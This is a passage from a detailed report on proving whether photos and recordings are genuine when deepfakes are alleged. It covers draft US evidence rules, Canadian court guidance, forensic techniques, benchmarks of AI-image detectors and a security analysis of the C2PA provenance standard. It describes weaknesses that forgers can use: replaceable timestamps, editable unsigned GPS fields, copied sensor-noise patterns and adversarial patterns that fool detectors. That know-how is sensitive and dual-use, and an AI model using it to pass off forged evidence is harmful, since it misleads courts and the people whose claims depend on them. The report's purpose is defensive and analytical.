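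New York's highest court had taken a different view in February 2026, when it held by four votes to three that the videos in *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case, had not been properly authenticated. The videos appeared to show an adult having sex with a child, and the furniture in them matched the real room. The majority reasoned that most fabricated videos borrow details from real pictures, so a matching room proves little. It also noted that a party with technical skills had previously had custody of the videos. In dissent, Judge Madeline Singas objected that there was no evidence of a deepfake, and asked what expert testimony the court would now demand whenever a litigant alleged one.

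The New York majority was right about the furniture, and the same reasoning weakens the evidence of the bedroom and the tattoo in *Amyda*, since a forger with good photographs could have copied both. But a forger would also need the photographs, the skill and a motive, and these leave traces that the other side can look for. The New York majority thought it had evidence of skill and opportunity, whereas the defence in Iowa argued only that forgery was possible.

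### The draft rule on deepfakes

The Advisory Committee has been considering deepfakes since 2023 and has drafted a Rule 901(c) that would handle disputes over them in two steps. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item, wholly or partly, would first have to present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication. If the party did so, the judge could admit the item only if its proponent showed that it was more likely than not authentic. The challenger would normally have to give notice before trial. The draft also covers items that are self-authenticating under Rule 902.

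In the flood case, the insurer would need evidence to start an inquiry, and just calling the photograph a deepfake would not be enough. Another picture from the same minute showing dry doorsteps might be. The resident would then have to persuade the judge that the photograph is genuine. Swearing that the street looked like that would not ordinarily be enough because, according to the committee's draft note, a person with knowledge may sincerely believe a deepfake is real. The resident would probably need the phone, the original file and the pictures taken just before and after, or a forensic examiner's report.

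Capra accepts that the Iowa Court of Appeals handled *Amyda* as the draft would require. He bases his case for a new rule on disputes where the challenger does have evidence. Under Rule 901(a), the resident's testimony would still meet the threshold after the insurer produced its picture, because the strength of the opposing evidence doesn't change the threshold. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts already had the tools to deal with deepfakes, and she still thinks so, according to Starling Lab (2026).

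The draft applies only to generative AI, so a skilled forgery made by hand in older software would face the lower standard. A challenger may also be unable to produce the initial evidence because the other side holds the original file or the equipment. The defendant in *Martinez* wanted to inspect the wiretap system to find such evidence, but the judge refused.

In September 2026 Capra proposed adding a list of facts that could support the initial showing. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, gives all eight:

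- missing or anomalous metadata;
- inconsistent timestamps;
- unexplained edits or compression artefacts;
- no native file, when the proponent offers a version derived from it;
- gaps in the chain of custody that gave someone an opportunity to tamper;
- glitches in the sound or its synchronisation;
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools;
- independent evidence that contradicts the item.

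Brinsa observes that at most two of these describe something a person could see or hear in the item. The rest concern the file's history and circumstances. That emphasis would make provenance data more valuable in court, but it could also count against genuine pictures. The copy of the flood photograph on the social platform has no metadata, no native file and a gap in its custody, all because of ordinary copying. If judges treated those facts as enough, almost anything downloaded from a platform would have to meet the higher standard.

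### How often it happens

The committee asked the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, how often judges encounter such challenges. In January 2026 the Center sent a survey to federal trial and bankruptcy judges and the judges of two specialist courts, and 931 of them (45%) replied. Only fifteen said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and ten of those had seen it happen once.

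Four judges gave enough detail for the researchers to locate their cases, but the cases provide little guidance. In one, the expert report supporting the challenge arrived too late. Another concerned a zoomed-in clip rather than a deepfake. The docket in a third showed no dispute about evidence.

The remaining case, in Texas, was much more serious. A confidential informant gave the US government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the federal indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details came out in open court at the January 2026 sentencing in *United States v. Hernandez*. Brinsa stresses that nobody has established that generative AI produced the evidence. He adds that nothing on the public record suggests a forensic examination caught it.

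The case shows that false recordings can do great harm before any court rules on them, but it is weak evidence for draft Rule 901(c). Federal indictments come from grand juries, where the ordinary rules on authentication don't apply. Even at a trial, the draft would have covered this evidence only if the defence could show signs of generative AI. The survey is also limited, because it counts the challenges that judges remember and misses fakes that nobody questioned.

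### Output that everyone knows came from AI

Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that a party acknowledges came from AI, such as a facial recognition match or a program's comparison of two paintings. If a human expert offers an opinion, Rule 702 requires the judge to examine the facts and methods behind it. A party may be able to avoid that examination by having an employee who only ran the software present its output. Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's tests to that output. The rule would presumably cover a program's finding that the flood photograph was probably synthetic, if the insurer offered that finding without an expert.

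The committee published a first version in August 2025 and received more than seventy written comments. Many people thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad. They also disagreed about whether courts should ever admit AI output without an expert. The Department of Justice argued that the problem wasn't arising in practice. Nicole Owens, a federal defender in Idaho, replied that it was arising, but that trial judges often dealt with it without written opinions.

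The redrafted rule refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft note, the judge would usually consider whether anyone had tested the system in conditions like those of the case, and whether anyone independent of its developer had evaluated it.

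### The committee's decisions in 2026

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the new Rule 707 for comment until it had heard from technical experts in the autumn. It also concluded that an amendment on deepfakes was not warranted for now, citing the survey and the small number of cases, but chose to keep refining Rule 901(c) so that a text would be ready if needed. According to Brinsa, Furman said that getting the rule right was worth a year's delay.

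The experts spoke in Boston on 15 October. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she does not expect any scientific method to detect them in future. She thinks watermarks won't fill the gap entirely, because every company has its own scheme and no single check works on all content. She expects the schemes to improve but never to be fully dependable. Devin Norder, who works in product management at Meta, told the committee that people cannot tell recent models' output from authentic media, and that this output takes little time or money to make.

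Both work on provenance labels, so they know the subject well but also have a professional interest in an alternative to detection. Brinsa treats Anderson's view as an honest forecast rather than a proven result. The panel also included Farid and a NIST specialist.

The committee had still not approved the deepfake draft when Brinsa wrote on 20 October. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Their concerns included the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. So for now, federal courts apply the same threshold to a recording that one side calls a deepfake as to any other.

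### Can people tell by looking?

That threshold leaves the final decision to jurors, who may not be good at it. To test this, Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked each of 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify twenty-eight images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated (summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026).

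Overall, participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance. Their accuracy was at chance for images and audio, and below it for video and text. They too often accepted synthetic images and audio as genuine and dismissed genuine video and text as fabricated. Legal training made no difference. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since people were most confident about the medium they judged worst.

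With only twenty-eight items, the scores depend a good deal on which ones the researchers chose. The participants also judged the items without context, whereas a juror hears witnesses and learns where a recording came from. The study is therefore mainly evidence against judging by appearance. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge identified two deepfake videos partly because the speaker was monotone and her mouth movements did not match the words. The judge also had another video of the same woman for comparison. Better software will remove the odd mouth movements, but a forger can't do much about a genuine video that the other side already has.

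Wang, Cerrone and Sevier conclude that neither Rule 707 nor Rule 901(c) would cover the whole problem. They propose that once a challenger identifies a specific, articulable basis for suspecting AI, the proponent must prove authenticity by a preponderance of the evidence. This seems an easier first step for the challenger than the committee's. Judges would then routinely consider technical screening, provenance, chain of custody and expert help, without treating any one as decisive.

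### Canada

Canadian courts apply a similar threshold under the Canada Evidence Act, which requires a party offering an electronic document to provide evidence capable of supporting a finding that the document is what it is purported to be. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that the Council, a body of the country's senior judges, released updated guidance on AI tools and deepfakes in October 2026. Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the guidance is not binding and creates no new law. It directs judges to existing tools: authentication, reliability, weight, chain of custody and cross-examination.

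Canada's guidance warns about fabricated evidence and also about false claims that genuine evidence is fake. It advises judges to decide such claims on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting them merely because deepfakes exist nor dismissing them out of hand. It cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court acknowledged that the technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage. This is close to the reasoning in *Amyda*. But the guidance leaves the judge to weigh the allegation case by case, whereas draft Rule 901(c) would fix what each side has to prove and in which order.

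*Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that the Canada Evidence Act presumes electronic evidence to be authentic and accurate if the system storing it was working properly at the time. Kelly Friedman, a litigator, objects that many deepfakes could easily meet this standard. Her objection seems right for a file that came from somewhere else, since a working phone stores a fake as accurately as a genuine recording. Archivists make a similar presumption, but theirs rests on an organisation's reliance on its own records.

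Mach found no reported civil rulings in Canada on an attempt to use deepfake evidence. Ontario is nevertheless drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text was due in November.

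## How do forensic examiners test a file with no reliable label?

In 1851 the photographer Marcus Root examined some American daguerreotypes, early photographs on metal plates, under a microscope. The Reverend Levi Hill had promoted them as the product of a colour process, but Root found that the colour had been added by hand. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an American body of forensic practitioners, lists this as the first documented authentication of a photograph. Examiners of digital files also look for traces of how a picture was made and handled, but saving the file again removes many of these traces.

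### From the phone to the report

Suppose the insurer in the flood case hires an examiner. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025) prescribes no single method, but together with ISO/IEC 27037, the international guideline on collecting digital evidence, it leads to roughly this order of work:

1. The examiner writes down competing propositions, such as "this is an unaltered photograph of the street" and "someone raised the water". A case manager may hold back irrelevant facts, such as an old conviction of the resident's, that could bias the result.
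2. The examiner acquires the earliest available copy, from the phone if possible. Under ISO/IEC 27037, anyone handling the phone should disturb its data as little as they can and account for any change they couldn't avoid.
3. The examiner hashes the file, stores it, and works only on a duplicate with the same digest.
4. The examiner logs each step at the time, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.
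5. The examiner studies the file's structure and the scene, and compares the file with known samples from the same device or software.
6. A second person with comparable training reviews the findings.

A draft guide from OSAC, a US organisation that develops forensic standards, points out that the hash in step 3 shows that the duplicate is exact but not that the scene is true.

Getting samples for comparison may alter the evidence. In one of SWGDE's worked examples, police seize two phones and want to know whether either took certain pictures. The analyst needs to take new pictures with both phones for comparison, but doing so changes the data on them, so the analyst asks permission first.

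SWGDE also warns that a skilled person can alter a single still image without leaving traces an examiner could find, so it recommends examining a series of pictures or a video, and asking who had the access, time, skill and software to make the alteration.

### File structure and metadata

Besides pixels and metadata, a JPEG file has compression settings and often a small preview image, and phones and editing programs arrange these parts differently. An examiner can compare the arrangement with samples from the same phone model running the same software version. If the metadata names a phone but the arrangement matches a desktop editor, someone has probably saved the file since it left the phone. Sometimes an editor changes the main picture but leaves the old preview in place, and the preview can show what the picture looked like before the edit.

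When a platform recompresses a picture, it writes a new file that loses most of this evidence but carries evidence about the platform. For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) uploaded 60,000 images to each of Facebook, X and Telegram and downloaded them again. X saved pictures at JPEG quality 87 and Telegram at 85, while Facebook varied the setting between 61 and 92. Facebook also shrank anything wider than 720 pixels to that width. A file 720 pixels wide therefore casts doubt on a claim that it came straight from a modern phone, although platforms change these settings and many programs can produce the same size.

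### Compression history

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers, which represent coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. It then rounds each number to a multiple of a step size. Larger steps make the file smaller but reduce the picture's quality.

Two rounds of compression can leave a recognisable pattern. Suppose the first save rounds values to multiples of 7, giving 0, 7, 14, 21 and 28. If the second save rounds these to multiples of 3, they become 0, 6, 15, 21 and 27. A picture saved only once with a step of 3 would also contain 3, 9, 12, 18 and 24, so their absence points to an earlier save. Real files are messier, but an examiner can look for such gaps across thousands of image blocks.

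Double compression alone is weak evidence of tampering, since the newspaper and the platform both cause it. A difference between parts of one picture is stronger evidence. In another SWGDE example, most of the images show no sign of lossy compression, but a large portion of one image has the 8-by-8 block pattern. The light, scale and depth of field in that portion are also wrong, and the analyst concludes that someone manipulated the image.

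Heavy recompression can hide such differences by rounding the image's values again, and resizing shifts the old block boundaries. The stranger in the flood example took a screenshot before altering the water, and the platform compressed the result again. An examiner with only the platform's copy might find little trace of the edit in its compression.

### Sensor noise

Each pixel on a camera sensor responds to light slightly differently, so one may read slightly high in every picture and its neighbour slightly low. Examiners call this pattern photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. To measure it, they take many pictures with the camera, use a filter to remove most of the scene from each, and average what is left. Random noise mostly cancels out in the average, while the fixed pattern stays.

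The examiner filters the questioned picture in the same way and calculates how closely its noise matches the camera's pattern. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for six pixels and two phones.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned picture | +3 | 0 | +1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | |
| Phone A | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | 0.79 |
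| Phone B | −1 | +2 | +1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | −0.07 |

Because each row averages zero, the correlation is *r* = Σ*xy* / √(Σ*x*² × Σ*y*²), where *x* is a value from the questioned picture and *y* is the phone's value for the same pixel. For phone A, the products add up to 11. The squares add up to 16 for the picture and 12 for the phone, so *r* = 11 / √192, or about 0.79. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and a value near 0 suggests no connection.

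Real correlations are usually much lower because the pattern is faint. But a full picture has millions of pixels, so even a low correlation can be very unlikely to arise by chance. The examiner compares it with correlations for pictures known to come from that phone and from other phones.

Compression removes fine detail, including much of the sensor noise. Cropping and resizing move the pixels, so the examiner must work out the original scale and position before making a comparison. A low correlation in a platform's copy is therefore poor evidence that another camera took the picture. SWGDE notes more generally that a lack of support for a camera doesn't rule it out.

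A high correlation can also be misleading. In 2021 Massimo Iuliani, Marco Fontani and Alessandro Piva questioned whether each device's noise pattern is still unique, because phones now process pictures so heavily that different devices can produce similar noise. A forger with enough pictures from the resident's phone could estimate its pattern and add it to a fake.

### Why examiners don't answer yes or no

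The insurer would like to be told whether the photograph is genuine. The answer depends partly on the noise and partly on matters outside the examiner's expertise, such as whether the neighbours are telling the truth. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) therefore advises examiners to report how strongly their findings support one proposition over another. The measure is the likelihood ratio:

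LR = probability of the findings if proposition 1 is true / probability of the findings if proposition 2 is true

Suppose the insurer alleges that the resident copied the photograph from a stranger's post. Proposition 1 is that the resident's phone took the photograph, and proposition 2 is that another phone did. The examiner has only the newspaper's compressed copy, so she compresses her test pictures in the same way. In this invented example, 60% of the test pictures from the resident's phone and 2% of those from other phones give a correlation in the same range as the questioned photograph, so the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30.

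To use the likelihood ratio of 30, the court needs a starting probability based on the other evidence. If that probability is 20%, the odds that the resident's phone took the picture are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 30 gives odds of 30 to 4, or a probability of about 88%. That leaves about a 12% chance that another phone took the picture. A well-known error is to put that chance at 2%, which is how often other phones give such a result.

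The choice of propositions matters just as much. If the resident had used the same phone to photograph a fake flood on a computer screen, the noise would match equally well. The likelihood ratio between "the phone photographed the street" and "the phone photographed a screen" would be about 1, so the noise would not help the court decide which happened.

SWGDE tells examiners not to report numerical probabilities without a proper scientific foundation. In practice, that often leaves them with verbal statements of support.

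### AI detectors after a trip through a platform

An AI-image detector, usually a model trained on photographs and AI-generated images, scores how likely a new picture is to be synthetic. Such detectors might let examiners skip much of this work. Researchers can measure a detector's error rates on thousands of pictures, but those rates depend heavily on what has happened to the pictures.

Dell'Anna and colleagues trained six detectors on unshared images, then tested them on images before and after upload to social platforms. One detector, NPR, relies on relationships between neighbouring pixels. It caught every image from the generator Stable Diffusion XL before sharing, but only 62% after X, 32% after Telegram and 21% after Facebook. The platforms' processing fairly clearly caused these losses, because X doesn't resize or compress pictures of 768 by 768 pixels or less, and NPR's results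 on images that small hardly changed after upload to X. Another detector, MISLNet, mistook genuine images for generated ones. It correctly accepted 99% of one set of genuine portraits before sharing, but only 41% after Facebook.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 10,000 photographs and 10,000 AI images through messaging and social platforms two to six times. Separately, they printed the pictures or displayed them on a screen, then scanned or photographed them. They tested 17 detectors and 10 general-purpose AI models on the images, and 192 people on a smaller set. For a selection of those tested, the table gives the percentage of AI images they caught.

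| | Original | After platforms | After printing or display |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5 | 92.8 | 64.3 |
| DIRE | 89.7 | 90.3 | 1.4 |
| AIDE | 79.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| SAFE | 98.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 79.4 | 69.2 |
| People, news-type scenes | 46.2 | 23.3 | 29.2 |

SAFE was the best of the 17 detectors on original AI images but the worst once the images had been through the platforms. Its accuracy on genuine photographs rose from 88% to 99%, because it now classified nearly every image as real. After seeing a few labelled examples, people improved and caught 42% of the news-type AI images that had been through the platforms.

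Detectors also fall behind new generators. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 published detectors, as released, on images from 26 recent generators, and most scored close to chance. The detector AIDE accepted 99.3% of the photographs but caught only 0.1% of the AI images. After retraining on a small sample from the same generators, it caught 88.2%. This second test favoured the detector, since an examiner seldom knows which generator to train for. *REALIS* (2026) reports a milder decline in AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI image higher than a random photograph. The average AUC was about 0.86 on its ordinary test images and 0.75 on those from its "Expert" set of generators.

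### Fakes that really circulated

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them in support of false claims about events, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. Reviewers confirmed each AI image from evidence such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. The ten detectors that work mainly from visual features averaged 58% balanced accuracy, a measure that weights AI images and photographs equally and on which guessing scores 50%. One of them, PE-518, scored 61%, compared with an average of 95% on eight other benchmarks.

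General-purpose models did better, led by Gemini-3.8-Flash at 79%. Part of their advantage came from captions, watermarks and other material around the picture, which served as rough provenance information. When the researchers cropped this material out of 126 posts, the models' detection rate fell by an average of 13 percentage points.

Small edits were the hardest to detect. Yu and colleagues had the originals of 20 edited images, and for 17 of them, most of the 24 systems accepted both versions. In one case, someone had erased two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the systems told the two versions apart. The stranger's change to the water level is the same kind of edit.

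The collection over-represents fakes that somebody exposed, so the rates may not hold for fakes in general. An examiner can still use them to estimate how much a detector's verdict should change the probability that a picture is AI-made. On average, the ten visual detectors flagged 27.6% of the AI images and 11.6% of the photographs, so a flag at those rates has a likelihood ratio of 27.6 / 11.6, or about 2.4. If the other evidence suggests a 10% chance that a picture is AI-made, the flag raises that chance to 21%, and a verdict of "real" lowers it only to 8%. Gemini flagged 60% of the AI images and 1.6% of the photographs, for a ratio of about 38, so its flag would raise the same 10% to 81%.

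### How far better training helps

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports more hopeful results from a competition in which 20 final entries were tested on clean images and on images with up to five random distortions, such as blur and compression. The winning team's AUC fell only from 0.997 on clean images to 0.972 on distorted ones. The ninth-placed team scored almost the same on clean images, 0.995, but dropped to 0.834 on distorted ones. Detectors can therefore be robust to distortion, but a high score on clean images doesn't guarantee it.

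The competition's distortions came from software, though, and its AI images were wholly generated, not real photographs with small edits. Two members of the winning team, Zijian Yu and Jun Lan, later co-wrote *WildAIGC-Bench*, which reports much lower scores. In *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Konstantinidou and Papadopoulou (2025) also found that better design choices greatly improved detection on social media images, and that simply adding training data doesn't always help.

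Some published figures are unreliable because of how researchers built the test. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector that seemed to improve when the images were compressed, which makes little sense. The photographs and the AI images had different compression histories, and saving them all at one quality setting halved the apparent improvement. *TextRich* (2026) used AI images in PNG format and some real ones in JPEG, and JPEG compression did the most damage to its best detector.

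Unlike these tests, *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) includes deliberate attempts to fool a particular detector, made by adding patterns confined to bands like those in a meme. Detectors with an AUC of about 0.99 on clean files performed much worse on the altered files and were often confident in their wrong answers.

### What examiners need from a provenance system

The newspaper should keep the resident's file exactly as it arrived, alongside the cropped version, because a signed history can record an editor's crop but can't restore the sensor noise or compression traces that the newspaper's software removed. Handling logs should include technical settings as well as names and dates. If a platform recorded how it resized and compressed a picture, an examiner could put test pictures through the same steps and measure error rates that apply to the case.

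Reference samples, like an archive's registers, need to be kept by an independent party, because a forger who supplies both the doubtful file and the samples can make them match. Camera makers and AI developers could deposit sample files for each software version with a laboratory or an archive. Some samples would have to come from ordinary users' devices, since a maker's test unit may not behave like a three-year-old phone.

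Anyone who offers a detector, including a watermark detector, should publish its miss rate and false alarm rate for each type of processing, and date the figures. An examiner can't calculate a likelihood ratio from a single accuracy figure, and such a figure would have hidden that SAFE was accepting almost everything.

Examiners can also use evidence that is too weak to show the public. Young and colleagues advise companies to give forensic investigators access to lower-confidence provenance signals. They consider fingerprints useful for manual examination in high-risk cases. A possible fingerprint match could mislead readers if it appeared as a label on a post, but an examiner could follow it to the newspaper's copy of the flood photograph.

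## How does C2PA tie a history to a file, and where does it break?

C2PA records a picture's history as it happens, whereas a forensic examiner infers it afterwards from unintentional traces. The camera writes the first entry when it takes the picture, and each later program adds and signs another. C2PA (2026) sets out the rules in version 2.3 of its technical specification, published in January. The current version, 2.4, followed in April.

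### Assertions, claim and signature

C2PA's basic unit is the assertion, a labelled statement about the file. Suppose the resident's phone supports C2PA. When the resident photographs the flooded street, the camera app writes several assertions: a record that it created the picture, the phone's model and settings, a thumbnail, and a hash of the file. The app lists these in a claim, which contains a hash of each assertion and the name of the program that built the list, and signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which a JPEG stores ahead of the image data.

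The signature covers only the claim, but that is enough to protect the assertions. If the stranger changes the phone model in one of them, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and updating the claim to match invalidates the signature.

A claim can contain two lists of assertions, "created" and "gathered". C2PA attributes the created assertions to the signer, but not the gathered ones, which come from another source, such as a person typing. If the resident types the street's name into the camera app, the name belongs in the "gathered" list.

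### The hard binding and its exclusions

A standard manifest must have exactly one hard binding, which is a hash of the file. In a JPEG, the manifest containing the hash is itself part of the file, so a hash of the whole file would have to cover itself. C2PA solves this with an exclusion range, a stretch of bytes that the hash skips. The app reserves space for the manifest, hashes everything outside that space, and then fills in the hash.

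Leaving the manifest out of the hard binding does little harm, because the signature protects it separately. But since version 2.2 the specification has also let apps exclude ordinary metadata such as Exif. Where possible, C2PA advises apps to include metadata in the hard binding, and to use a single exclusion range so that nobody can insert data unnoticed. A validator, the program that checks a manifest, reports any additional exclusions it finds with a code that C2PA classes as informational, not as a failure.

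A signer is responsible for the accuracy of metadata only if the app copies it into a created assertion, even when the hard binding's hash already protects it from change. C2PA gives the example of a GPS position in Exif. The location shown beside a signed photograph may therefore be unprotected, protected but not vouched for, or asserted by the signer.

Version 2.3 extended embedded manifests to plain text. Software writes the manifest as a run of Unicode characters that don't appear on screen, and a hash ties it to the visible words.

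### One capture and one crop

The newspaper's editor now opens the resident's picture in a program that also supports C2PA and crops out the neighbour. The program checks the phone's manifest, copies it into the new file and records the old picture as an ingredient, C2PA's term for a file that went into making another. It then adds its own manifest.

| | Phone's manifest | Newspaper's manifest |
|---|---|---|
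| Signer | Camera app | Editing program |
| Actions | Created | Opened, cropped |
| Ingredient | None | The phone's picture, with the result of checking its manifest |
| Hard binding | Hash of the full picture | Hash of the crop |
| Thumbnail | Full picture in miniature | Crop in miniature |

A reader's validator can check the newer hard binding against the pixels, but not the phone's, because the reader doesn't have the uncropped picture. The phone's signature still shows that the phone signed a picture with a particular hash. The reader has to rely on the editing program's record that the crop came from this picture and that the editor did nothing else to it. Version 2.3 recommends, but doesn't require, that a program declare whether its list of actions is complete.

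The phone's thumbnail offers some independent evidence. It is small, but the phone signed it, so a reader can compare the water in it with the water in the crop. Unfortunately, the thumbnail also shows the neighbour, whom the editor cropped out.

C2PA lets the editing program redact (remove) the thumbnail from the phone's manifest. The phone's signature is still valid because it covers the claim, which contains the thumbnail's hash, not the thumbnail itself. The program must list the removal in its own claim, and the entry shows what kind of assertion is missing. Nobody may redact a hard binding or the record of actions. The editor can therefore protect the neighbour without breaking the provenance chain, but readers lose their best evidence about the water.

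### Timestamps, trust lists and conformance

The phone's clock may be wrong, so the camera app should get a trusted timestamp if possible. It sends a hash derived from its signature to a time-stamping authority, an independent server that signs the hash together with the current time. The timestamp shows that the signature existed by that time, but not when the resident took the picture. Without a timestamp, a manifest stops being valid once the signer's certificate expires.

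C2PA maintains one list of approved certification authorities for signers and another for time-stamping authorities. A validator can classify a manifest as well-formed, valid or trusted, in increasing order of strictness. A well-formed manifest follows the format's rules. A valid one also has a working signature and hasn't changed since the signer made it. A trusted one also has a certificate from an authority the validator accepts, normally one on C2PA's list. If the stranger invented a company, made a certificate for it and signed the doctored flood picture, the manifest could be valid but wouldn't be trusted. Validators may also let users add signers they know personally, as a newspaper could do for its own photographers.

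C2PA opened a conformance program in June 2025 to help buyers choose products. It covers products that make manifests, validators and certification authorities. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) reports that 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026 and that more were waiting. The program also grades the security of products that sign. Google's Pixel Camera app reached Assurance Level 2, the highest level defined so far.

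If a validator has made every check and reports a manifest as trusted, the result establishes that:

- someone able to use the private key signed this claim;
- nobody has altered the claim or its remaining assertions since;
- the bytes outside the exclusion ranges are the ones the signer hashed;
- an accepted authority issued the signer's certificate.

A trusted timestamp shows the latest date the signature could have been made. Everything else depends on the signer. Readers have to trust that the software correctly recorded what it did, that no attacker has been able to use the key, and that the phone was pointed at a street rather than a picture of one.

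### An independent security analysis

Golaszewski and colleagues examined whether C2PA delivers even the guarantees in that list. Their study, released in April 2026 and revised in June, covers version 2.2 of the specification, selected validators and version 0.1 of the conformance program. An accompanying summary extends the criticism of the specification to versions 2.3 and 2.4. One of the researchers works at the NSA, which had promoted Content Credentials a year earlier.

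Part of the study is a formal-methods analysis, in which researchers describe a protocol mathematically and use software to work out how it can run when an attacker interferes. The study's keywords include CPSA, the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, a program that starts from what one participant has seen and derives what the others could have done. The analysis showed that a validator that accepts a manifest doesn't necessarily have the same timestamp as the program that signed it. This result applies to any product that follows the design, whereas the tests of individual validators show only how those products behaved.

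Golaszewski and colleagues judge C2PA against five security goals. The first two come from C2PA's own specifications, and the researchers consider the other three essential for any such system.

| Goal | What a conforming validator should do | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Detect tampering with the credentials | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | Detect changes outside the exclusion range | C2PA |
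| Timestamp agreement | Have the same timestamp as the signing program | The study |
| Validator consistency | Agree with other conforming validators that use the same specification version and trust lists | The study |
| Strong file integrity | Detect a change to any part of the file | The study |

The study concludes that C2PA achieves none of the five goals, though nobody has broken the signatures and the study accepts that the underlying cryptography is sound. If the signer's key is safe, a validator can still detect a change to any protected byte. C2PA fails to meet its own two goals because validators may accept keys known to be compromised, and whoever controls such a key can sign anything. The fault is in how C2PA combined the parts. C2PA (2025) had explained that it preferred established, battle-tested technologies to new ones, but such technologies can still be unsafe in combination.

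### Replaceable timestamps

The signing program signs the data before it obtains a timestamp for the signature, so nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues found that someone can replace the timestamp without detection. When they altered the one on a test image, validators displayed the new date with no warning that it might not be the original. They also found that conforming validators may accept conflicting timestamps as valid.

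An honest authority certifies only the present time, so a replacement timestamp from one would make a signature look newer, not older, than it is. But if the flood photograph's timestamp was replaced with one from a week after the flood, the insurer could argue that the resident produced the picture to support a claim. Golaszewski and colleagues propose recording the time in a timestamped assertion that the signature covers.

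### Revocation and the Nikon certificate

When an attacker gains use of a signing key, the authority that issued the key's certificate can revoke the certificate. This helps only if validators check for revocation, which C2PA makes optional. Under version 2.3, a manifest can't be valid if a check reports that the certificate was revoked. But if the validator skips the check or can't reach the server, it records that only as information, not as a failure.

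C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional out of concern for privacy. It relies on the Online Certificate Status Protocol, in which software asks a server about one certificate at a time. The query can reveal to the server's operator whose pictures someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues prefer revocation lists, because a validator can download a whole list and search it without disclosing which entry it needs. C2PA forbids signing programs to use these lists because they are large and slow to download. It recommends that the program check its own certificate just before signing and attach the result. This shows that the certificate had not been revoked at that time, but it can't reveal a compromise discovered later.

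In November 2025, Nikon revoked the certificate for the Z6 III, the camera that Horshack got to sign an AI image. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the image's signature as valid, while another conforming validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, and C2PA had no requirement that would have ensured that people viewing the image learned of it.

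The disagreement between the two tools is itself a problem. Golaszewski and colleagues found that validators also gave conflicting answers about whether AI had generated an image. They blame missing information in manifests, such as the specification version, overly liberal policies, and certification without checking source code. Version 2.3 of the specification lets a validator support just one version and ignore features it doesn't recognise. A newspaper that reports a successful check should therefore name the validator and the date.

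### Excluded bytes and the Pixel's location field

Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts a photograph's GPS data in an exclusion range, so the owner can remove the location before sharing the picture without breaking the signature, but anyone else can also change it. Golaszewski and colleagues gave a Pixel photograph a false location, and Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, displayed it without detecting the change. If the resident had used this phone, the stranger could have made the flood photograph appear to have been taken in another town.

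Under C2PA's rules, the signer vouches only for created assertions, so Google had not vouched for that location. But a person looking at a verification page can hardly be expected to know this. The validator displayed an unprotected value alongside protected ones, and the signature made them all look equally reliable. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest additional signatures, so that the owner can remove the location but nobody can replace it unnoticed. Validators could instead hide unprotected values or mark them clearly, which would be simpler and wouldn't require new cameras.

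Exclusions can also undermine a timestamp. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, October 2026) presents an edited picture of winning lottery numbers whose credentials dated it to hours before the draw. The time-stamping authority had worked as intended, but a timestamp applies only to data that the signature covers, and C2PA allows parts of a file to be left unsigned.

### What certification checks

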